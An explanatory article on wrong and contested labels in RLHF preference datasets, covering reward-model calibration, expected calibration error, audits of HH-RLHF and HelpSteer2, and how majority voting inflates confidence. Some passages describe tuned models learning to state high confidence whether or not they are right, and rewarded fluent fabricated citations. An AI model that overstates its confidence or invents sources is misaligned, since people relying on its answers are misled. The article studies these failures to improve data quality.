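# Errors in preference datasets and their effect on the calibration of reward models and language models

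## Preference data, reward models and calibration

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label that marks one as better. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training, once it can follow instructions, to steer it toward the kind of answer people prefer. They usually call this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when another language model supplies the labels.

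Some labels in preference datasets are wrong, and others are right only for the person who gave them. These defects can make a model's answers worse and damage its calibration, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right. People who rely on a language model have to decide which answers to check, and a confident tone doesn't help them decide if the model uses it for both right and wrong answers.

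### From prompts to a tuned model

One language model, or two different ones, writes two responses to each prompt in a set. A labeller reads both and marks one as chosen, which leaves the other as rejected. The prompt and its two labelled responses make one preference pair.

The labeller may be a person or a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, relied on crowdworkers, while the company's later *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback to judge harm. Both kinds of label are judgments rather than facts like the answer to a sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

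Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. They typically take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score of the response. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparisons between two items at a time:

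P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A gap of 2.2 gives 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)) ≈ 1/1.11 ≈ 0.9, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer A nine times in ten. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one.

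Training adjusts the scores so as to lower this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2.2 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.11. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the label is inverted, so the higher-scoring response is marked as rejected, the same gap gives a loss of 2.3, about twenty times the loss with the correct label. A few wrong labels can therefore strongly affect a reward model that is otherwise confident.

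The loss also matters for calibration because it favours probabilities that match the frequency of the labels. If 100 people label the same two responses and 90 of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(90/10), or about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Whether A is true affects the loss only through the labels. Where a dataset holds only one label per pair, the model can learn the frequency only by pooling similar pairs.

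The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct.

The last step is to change the language model itself. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for doing this into reward-based and reward-free ones. The standard reward-based method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly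 on the preference pairs. It still uses an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the same Bradley–Terry loss.

The relation also describes the theoretical optimum of PPO with the penalty, which depends strongly on β. With β at 1, a reward gap of 2.2 multiplies the starting model's odds for the better response by nine. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^22, more than three billion, and a preference that nine in ten labellers shared becomes a near certainty. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move towards it.

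### Calibration and how to measure it

When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. For a language model, the predicted event is usually that its answer is correct.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, the share of predictions that came true, and they average these differences with each bin weighted by its size:

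ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take 100 answers (the numbers are invented) in three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

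The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. Over all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.58, a difference of 0.11. The ECE is larger because it uses absolute differences, so the model's underconfidence in the lowest bin does not offset its overconfidence in the other two.

However, errors within a single bin do cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain in two different weather patterns. If it rains on 20% of the days in one pattern and 40% in the other, the pooled frequency is 30%, so the statistic shows no error even though the forecast was wrong in both patterns. The same can happen with a reward model that is overconfident on one kind of prompt and underconfident on another.

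### Three quantities that papers call calibration

Two papers on "calibration in RLHF" may have measured different things. Thies and colleagues point out that the term has several senses in this literature, and Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separate confidence that researchers compute from token probabilities from confidence that the model expresses in words. That leaves three quantities to keep apart:

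| Quantity | Where it comes from | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probability of the reward model | the logistic function of the reward gap | how often labellers prefer that response |
| Answer probability of the tuned model | the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer | how often the answer is correct |
| Verbalized confidence of the tuned model | a number or phrase in its output, such as "confidence: 9 out of 10" | how often the answer is correct |

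A model can be well calibrated on one measure of confidence and poorly calibrated on another. For example, a tuned model might answer 100 multiple-choice questions and get 60 right. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the letter it picks and states a confidence of 9 out of 10 on every question, its answer probabilities have an ECE of zero and its verbalized confidence has an ECE of 0.3.

Now imagine the reward model behind it. The labellers could not check the facts, and when they saw the same answer once with a stated confidence of 9 and once with a 6, they preferred the 9 in 80% of cases. A reward model that assigns 0.8 to such pairs is perfectly calibrated. It predicts the labellers exactly, and PPO against its scores would push the tuned model to state a 9 whether or not the answer is right. Good calibration in the reward model is no protection here, because its target is the labellers'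 choice. (That tuned models do in fact crowd toward the top of the scale is a finding of Leng and colleagues, among others.)

A reward model can also rank responses accurately but be poorly calibrated. Doubling every reward gap doesn't change the ranking of responses or the accuracy on preference pairs, but it turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.99. Thies and colleagues computed the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Models with a low ECE also tended to have high accuracy, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting constraints.

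Little research connects the rows of the table. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and reports an ECE below 0.1 for the methods whose calibration it examines in detail. It leaves out PPO and DPO to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from everything else that tuning changes. Thies and colleagues also leave the effect of a reward model's calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

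### Why reward models need each pair in both orders

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes an easy mistake in computing the ECE of a reward model. Datasets store the chosen and rejected responses in fixed positions. The mistake is to use the probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response as the model's confidence, and to count the prediction as correct if the chosen response has the higher score. The chosen response has the higher score exactly when that probability is above 0.5, so every bin above 0.5 has an accuracy of 100% and every bin below it has an accuracy of zero, whatever the quality of the model.

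A reward model is calibrated if, for example, it gives one response in each of 100 pairs a probability of 0.7 and labellers prefer that response in 70 of them. When the pairs are stored with the chosen response first, the model's probability for the first response is 0.7 in 70 pairs and 0.3 in the other 30. The naive procedure then calculates an accuracy of 100% in the 0.7 bin and 0% in the 0.3 bin. Accuracy differs from probability by 0.3 in both bins, so the procedure gives an ECE of 0.3 even though the model has no calibration error.

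Shen and colleagues therefore enter every pair twice, once with the chosen response first and outcome 1, and once with the rejected response first and outcome 0. In the example, the bin at 0.7 now holds 70 records with outcome 1 and 30 with outcome 0, which are the reversed copies of the other pairs. The observed frequency is 70%, which matches the predicted probability. The bin at 0.3 likewise has an observed frequency of 30%, so the ECE is zero. An older method uses the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence and gives the same overall ECE, but its values run only from 0.5 to 1. *RewardUQ* also includes both orders, which doubles the size of the evaluation set.

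Even the corrected ECE should be reported with accuracy. Shen and colleagues note that a predictor that always outputs the average label has an ECE of zero. When the data include each pair in both orders, that average is 0.5, so a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated but useless. A drop in ECE may mean that a model's predicted probabilities better match how often it is right, or only that it has learned less about which responses people prefer.

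### The datasets and their audits

A handful of public datasets turn up again and again in this research.

HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset from Bai and colleagues, has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), crowdworkers either asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses, or tried to get harmful output from it and picked the more harmful one, without explicit guidelines on what counted as harmful.

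OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the responses in *UltraFeedback* (2023), and these ratings determine which response in each pair is labeled as chosen. A widely used version has about 62,000 training pairs.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) contains human grades for two responses to each of 10,679 prompts. Each response is graded from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. Unlike chosen/rejected labels, these grades show how far apart the two responses are.

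*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), by Ji, Hong and colleagues at Peking University, contains 166,800 preference records and covers 19 categories of harm. Much of the data has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a response can be labelled more helpful than the alternative but also more harmful.

An audit is a systematic search of a preference dataset for records that are wrong or misleading. Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute, because many wrong labels may lower them too little for anyone to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping a random 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

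In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the preference pairs in HH-RLHF. For each pair, they measured the probability a language model assigned to the recorded label, first with the pair alone and then with a similar pair in the prompt as an example. They flagged labels whose probability shifted unusually far in either direction. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each flagged pair side by side with the similar pair that contradicted it most. In the training data, Song and colleagues flipped or removed the labels they took to be inverted, but exempted pairs with rare prompts from removal. Djuhera and colleagues used a simpler check, which was whether an independent reward model also scores the chosen response higher. Both audits count disagreements with a second judge, which is itself a model and can be wrong.

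The defects that affect calibration fall into four groups. The first is inverted labels, which mark the worse response as chosen. These errors may be random, or they may systematically favour a feature such as a confident tone or great length. The second is disagreements recorded as certainties, as when labellers split six to four and the dataset keeps only the winner. The third is labels biased against answers that admit doubt, so that a response with a hedge such as "I think" or "perhaps" can lose to the same response without it. The fourth is coverage gaps, which are kinds of prompt, response or contrast that a dataset barely contains. Researchers have to examine the dataset as a whole to find these gaps, because an audit of individual pairs cannot detect missing ones.

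## How audits find wrong labels, and how many they find

Preference datasets don't include verified labels to check against, so to find a wrong label, an auditor needs a second label for the same pair and a reason to trust it more than the recorded one. The second label may come from a person, a reward model or a language model that reads both responses. Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on this choice, and published estimates for HH-RLHF alone differ by more than a factor of two.

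### Agreement between annotators

The simplest check is to count how often two people agree when they label the same pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two such counts. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people who picked at random would agree on about half the pairs.

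Turning agreement into an error rate takes assumptions. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently gets a share e of the pairs wrong. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With 72.6% agreement, e is then about 0.16, so 27% disagreement corresponds to only 16% wrong labels. With 63% agreement, e is about 0.25, but if Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong on the full 37%. Agreement could also be as low as about 72.5% with no wrong labels at all, if 55% of the pairs were toss-ups on which labellers split evenly.

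The agreement rate can't separate these cases, and when a pair has only two labels and they conflict, it doesn't show which one to correct. Some of the disagreement also reflects differences in what people want, which an auditor would want to keep.

### Checks by reward models

To judge each pair without paying for new labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, using the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they computed each model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

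The mean is what marks a suspect label. The spread is a poor guide, as three of the pairs that Wang and colleagues print illustrate:

| Prompt | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | incorrect label |
| help with an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | no clear preference |
| a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | strong, correct preference |

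Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of −5.86 gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.3%. But the ten models differed more over the singer's address, where the labeller had sensibly preferred a refusal. They differed least over the running routine, where both responses only asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted. Across the whole training set, the models also differed more at both extremes of the gap than in the middle.

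To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by mean gap, split them into groups of 500, and compared GPT-4's choices with the recorded labels. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the highest group, 16.4% in the lowest, and 54.4% in the group near zero, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The mean gap therefore separates good labels from bad ones well at the extremes but poorly near zero, so the 25% of pairs below zero must include many with no clearly better response.

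Another problem with the vote is that the ten models were trained on the same labels they are used to check. With enough training, a reward model can fit even a wrong label, and its gap on that pair becomes positive. The share of pairs with a gap below zero therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Djuhera and colleagues instead scored every pair in five public datasets with FsfairX, a reward model that other researchers had trained on a mixture of preference datasets. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a dataset of programming tasks, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. In HelpSteer, the two scores were close in most pairs, which suggests that many pairs contain nearly equivalent responses. A small scoring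 error can reverse the order of such a pair. The team also compared FsfairX with another reward model and reports similar results.

This check doesn't show how often the reward model itself is wrong. If its mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, a reward model that is right 75% of the time would agree with 75% of the labels in a flawless dataset. One that is right 95% of the time would show the same agreement if 22% of the labels were wrong. An agreement rate of 70–80% could therefore come from a nearly clean dataset or a badly flawed one.

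### Curation by people and language models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort at the company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and divided the checking between people and models.

People labelled a small part of the preference pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see if it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call these gold labels. Several language models then labelled a larger set, with similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. A vote among their answers decided each label, and the paper calls these silver labels.

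The pipeline trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and used the results to choose which pairs should get new labels. For each gold pair that the model ranked wrongly, the pipeline retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair that the model ranked correctly with a probability of 0.6, it retrieved four, and at 0.9 only one. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

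Humans did not review the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset unchanged if the best reward model from the earlier rounds predicted the same label with enough confidence. The selection also used a reward model trained only on human-verified data. The final training set for the Skywork reward models has 26 million pairs.

A pair can fail a consistency check because its label is wrong, because the responses are equally good, or because the reward model is mistaken, so the 14 million missing pairs can't be taken as a count of wrong labels. Wrong labels that the reward model also predicts with confidence are harder to notice, because those pairs pass the check without review.

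### The 2026 audit of HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2

Having a strong language model read every pair in a large dataset is expensive, so Song and colleagues at Google, in their audit of July 2026, reserved it for the pairs that a smaller model had flagged. For HH-RLHF the full procedure has five steps:

1. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector. For every pair, the program looks up the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts, its neighbours.
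2. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, reads the conversation and both responses in random order. The program records the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice.
3. The model reads the pair again, this time with one neighbour and its label in the prompt as an example. The change in log probability measures the neighbour's influence. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for instance, the influence is ln(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69. The program does this for all 15 neighbours and takes the average.
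4. Shifts are larger for some topics than for others, so the program compares each average with those of the pair's neighbourhood and expresses the difference in standard deviations. It flags the pairs whose result lies furthest from the median of the dataset, in either direction.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the arbitrator, receives each flagged pair together with the neighbour that lowered its probability most. It decides whether either label is objectively wrong, and which one. Its instructions are to let toss-ups and matters of taste pass.

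Some flagged labels become more probable when the model sees a neighbour. The model found these labels very implausible at first, with a typical probability of about 2.5%, and the neighbour made them only somewhat less so. Labels at the negative end look ordinary until the model sees a neighbour, when their typical probability falls from about 17% to 4%. A filter that searches only for improbable labels, without using neighbours, missed 965 of 968 errors of this kind.

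The flagging step is still imprecise. Such rankings are commonly measured by the chance that a random faulty pair ranks above a random sound one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The neighbour score reached 0.657. Ranking the pairs by their loss partway through DPO training did slightly better, at 0.706, but it requires the training run that the audit is supposed to precede.

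On the training data, Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 pairs, or 5.3%. Gemini returned a verdict on 8,485 of them and found a wrong label in 41% of the comparisons. The wrong label was on the flagged pair, its neighbour or both, and removing duplicates left 3,873 flawed records. These include dangerous advice preferred to a refusal, invented facts, needless evasions and responses that break off mid-sentence.

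Gemini found the flagged pair itself at fault in 32.4% of comparisons. The team put 1,490 randomly drawn pairs through the same arbitration, and Gemini found 14.9% of them at fault. Flagging thus roughly doubled the rate, but Gemini still found about two in three flagged pairs not at fault.

The same procedure flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test split, where a wrong label penalises a model for preferring the better response. In one flagged pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The labeller preferred a response that suggests a test drive over one that advises against driving and offers to call a car. Gemini judged this label alongside a neighbour in which a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge. The verdict hardly seems to depend on this neighbour, which also shows that prompts treated as similar can be only loosely related.

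Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test split. Song and colleagues then repeated the arbitration with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, models from two other companies. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, including some that Gemini had not confirmed, and all three confirmed only 38.

The arbitrators differed in strictness, finding a wrong label in 38.4%, 35.0% and 25.2% of the comparisons. Any two of them agreed on 60–68%. If agreement means giving the same yes-or-no verdict, that is only modestly better than chance, since independent judges who found errors at the same rates would agree on 53–57%. Agreement is low partly because the flagged pairs are hard cases by design. Even so, the 38 unanimous errors are much safer to rely on than the 191.

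HelpSteer2 needed a different version of the audit because its labels are grades. Song and colleagues took the 8,433 responses with the highest helpfulness grade, 4 out of 4, and measured how using each one as an example changed the probability of its neighbours with the same grade. They flagged 344 responses that made their neighbours much less probable. The program then searched for similar responses to similar prompts that were graded 0 or 1, and found 70 matches. The researchers used Gemini to judge whether the two responses in each match had the same flaw despite their opposite grades.

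It confirmed 18 of the 70 combinations, compared with 4 of 70 in a random sample where the program had not flagged the top-graded response. In one case, two users had asked for literature on road-reporting systems for a student project. One response listed reports and articles that Song and colleagues could not verify and received a 4, while the other cited equally doubtful studies and received a 1. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-formatted fabrications mislead annotators. This kind of error is especially harmful to calibration because it rewards a model for sounding sure of something it made up.

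### Why the published error rates differ

The estimates below range from about 15% to 39%. Two at the upper end need a closer look. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.97% for HH-RLHF, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives 20–40% for preference data in general.

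| Rate | Source | Unit | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9% | Song and colleagues | randomly drawn HH-RLHF pairs | Gemini calls the label wrong after comparing the pair with a contradicting neighbour |
| about 25% | Wang and colleagues | HH-RLHF training pairs | ten reward models on average score the rejected response higher |
| 20–30% | Djuhera and colleagues | pairs in four other datasets | one outside reward model scores the rejected response higher |
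| 20–40% | Gao and colleagues | results of earlier papers on several tasks | a person or model departs from a reference label |
| 38.97% | Pan and colleagues | apparently single HH-RLHF responses | the program Cleanlab flags the label |

Cleanlab is an open-source tool that compares a dataset's labels with a classifier's predictions and flags the labels that the predictions contradict. Pan and colleagues call the flagged records potentially noisy and use the flagged share of the dataset as a setting for a training method that leaves out suspect data. The tool flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF. That total is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the samples were probably individual responses, labelled good if chosen and bad if rejected.

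If so, the 39% is weak evidence of how many preferences are wrong. Whether a response is chosen depends on the response it is compared with. When two responses to the same question are both excellent, one still has to be rejected, and a classifier that sees only the rejected one will reasonably predict that it is good. Cleanlab then flags the label, even though it was correct as a comparison.

The other datasets in the paper fit this explanation. SHP, which consists of comparisons like HH-RLHF, has a rate of 47.77%. The rates are much lower for the datasets where Pan and colleagues worked with a grade for each response: 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback appears to have few wrong labels by this method, but the reward model of Djuhera and colleagues disagreed with 20–30% of UltraFeedback's labels.

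Gao and colleagues took their range from disagreement rates in earlier papers, not from an audit of a dataset. The rates were 19–37% for people who judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, around 30% for AI labellers on HH-RLHF, and 21–37% for reward models on various tasks. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as an expert's judgment. For AI labellers and reward models, though, the reference is usually an ordinary human label. When an AI labeller disagrees with a wrong human label in HH-RLHF, they count this as noise in the AI's labels. The figures are a useful guide to how much labellers of all kinds disagree, but they don't measure the share of wrong labels in any particular dataset.

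Only two of the estimates, 14.9% and about 25%, treat HH-RLHF as a set of comparisons. The 14.9% estimate comes from randomly drawn pairs, and its arbitrator was told to ignore toss-ups, so it is closer to what most people would call an error rate. If that rate held across the whole training set, about 24,000 labels would be wrong, of which the audit identified 3,873.

However, 14.9% is not a clean base rate, because Gemini saw each random pair beside whichever of its 15 neighbours contradicted it most, with a prompt about detecting contradictions. This may have exposed real errors that a reader of the single pair would have missed, but it may also have led Gemini to find fault with labels that merely differed from the neighbour's. Song and colleagues did not have random pairs judged alone, so the size of the effect is unknown.

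The rate also varied between samples. It was 19.7% in a smaller set of 350 random pairs from the training data, 18.4% in the random pairs from the test split, and 12.0% among pairs that no score had flagged. A stricter arbitrator would probably have lowered all of these rates. To measure a proper base rate, several people would need to judge a random sample of pairs one at a time, with the means to check facts. The Google audit of the training data involved no new human labels.

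### Biases that the auditor shares

Automatic audits are good at finding labels that break a pattern. If the pattern itself is wrong, they can turn the errors upside down.

In another invented example, each of 1,000 pairs has one response that is confident and false and one that is hedged and true. The labellers can't check the facts and choose the confident response in 800 pairs. Ten reward models trained on these labels all score the confident response higher in every pair, so their vote flags the 200 correct labels and passes the 800 wrong ones. If an auditor flipped the flagged labels, all 1,000 labels would favour the false response.

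Comparing a pair with its neighbours does not reveal this, because the labels of similar pairs carry the same bias. An outside model helps only to the extent that its preferences differ from those of the annotators. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a second round of ratings by GPT-4 would mostly measure how consistent it is. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models acting as judges often favour long or well-formatted responses, as human labellers may too.

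Song and colleagues' own attempt to validate the audit has the same problem. They asked three language models which response was better in each test pair. The models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all pairs, 73–83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed, and 87–95% of those that all three arbitrators had confirmed. The models mostly agreed with the arbitrators, but the arbitrators are language models too, and Song and colleagues concede that this agreement may partly reflect shared priors. Even among flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, the models rejected the human label in 53–61% of cases, so the flagging step already favours pairs on which language models and people differ. Using arbitrators from three companies reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all of them share.

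To catch mistakes that the annotators and the auditing model share, an audit needs evidence that comes from neither. The human annotators in the Skywork project got such evidence when they searched for a source or ran code. The arbitrator's prompts in the Google audit contain only the records and the instructions, so Gemini had to recognise false claims from what it had learned in training. It can catch an invented citation that way, but it is much less likely to notice that a confident answer is wrong if it would have given the same answer.

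## When annotators disagree or change their minds

In one prompt from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The annotators disagreed about which was better, but none of their labels is wrong, because some people want the list and others want the short answer.

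A split vote, unlike an inverted label, can accurately record a population in which, say, 60% prefer the long answer. The harm comes when the dataset keeps only the winner. For a 60–40 split, the reward gap should be ln(60/40), or about 0.4. But if every such pair carries the majority's label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the reward model learns to predict the majority's choice with near certainty.

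### Why annotators disagree

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators graded each response, and the paper treated a difference of one grade as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

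Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A pair can have several sources of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

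| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
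| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The samples are so small that any of these percentages could easily be off by ten points. Still, length is the most common factor in disagreements in both datasets, and errors are a factor in at most about a quarter of the contested pairs. Even in those pairs, the annotators may have labeled honestly, because one may have noticed a mistake that another missed, or they may have disagreed about how much it mattered. The two datasets differ most on refusals, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

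### How voting creates overconfidence

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A, and that a reward model sees many similar pairs. If the dataset records the choice of one random person per pair, 60% of the labels favour A. If it records the majority of three people, A wins when all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

Some developers go further and discard every pair on which the annotators disagree. All three annotators choose A in 21.6% of cases and B in 6.4%, so 28% of the pairs remain, and A wins 0.216/0.28 ≈ 77% of them.

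| What the dataset keeps | Labels for A | Reward gap that fits them |
|---|---|---|
| one random label per pair | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| majority of three | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| majority of five | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| unanimous triples only | 0.77 | 1.22 |

Keeping only the comparisons on which all three annotators agree makes the reward gap exactly three times as large, because the odds that three people all choose A rather than B are the cube of the odds for one person. With larger panels, both the majority and the unanimous labels approach 100% for A. Filtering by agreement therefore creates overconfidence even when no annotator has made a mistake.

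A test set that went through the same cleaning would hide the problem. The model's probability of 0.77 would match the 77% of test labels that favor A, giving an ECE of zero, although only 60% of people prefer A. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard release of HelpSteer2 has had this kind of cleaning, which leaves out samples with high disagreement.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in classifiers using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences relates, for instance whether one follows from the other. The baseline was temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Researchers choose the number that makes those probabilities best fit held-out labels.

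When the team fitted this number to majority labels, one classifier had an ECE of 10.55% against the annotators' actual split. Fitting it to a single random label per example reduced the ECE to 2.82%. Fitting it to the full distribution of 100 votes was no better, with an ECE of 3.22%. Results were similar for a second classifier.

In an artificial dataset where annotators split 70–30 on one group of examples, fitting the correction to majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against the actual split from 6.26% to 9.64%. A researcher who had only the majority labels would have reported an improvement. Temperature scaling divides every reward gap in a reward model in the same way, so reward models should show the same bias.

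Developers can also train the model on the share of votes each option received, instead of only the winner. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), this only slightly improved a classifier's calibration on subjective tasks. The datasets had three to five annotators per example, too few to show precisely how a larger group would split.

### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model should have smaller reward gaps on pairs that divide people. To see whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every individual label. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref:

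| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| no annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| contested | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Its average confidence on contested pairs was 0.798, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. At least one of the four annotators opposed the majority on each of these pairs, so at most 75% of the annotators can have agreed with the model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because even when 90% of the population agrees on a pair, at least one of four annotators will dissent about a third of the time. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident about contested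 pairs (0.722) than about agreed ones (0.751).

Training on every label lowered the model's confidence, as expected from the arithmetic of voting. The drop was about the same on agreed and contested pairs, so the model had learned that people often disagree but not which pairs they disagree on. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify contested pairs by their small reward gaps, but a contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing. The overall ECE can be low despite this failure, because overconfidence on contested pairs and underconfidence on agreed ones cancel within a bin.

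The team instead trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, where a large variance means that people value the response differently. These models ranked a contested pair above an agreed one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. That is an improvement, but still too unreliable for sorting individual pairs. The test is also noisy, because four annotators will all agree on about 16% of pairs that split the population 60–40.

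*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) compared a reward model's probabilities with estimates of how people would divide between two responses. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs and guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's probabilities differed from their average guess by 0.16 on prompts with one correct answer and by 0.26 on prompts with several. These are guesses about other people's preferences, but the paper found them more reliable than asking three people for their own.

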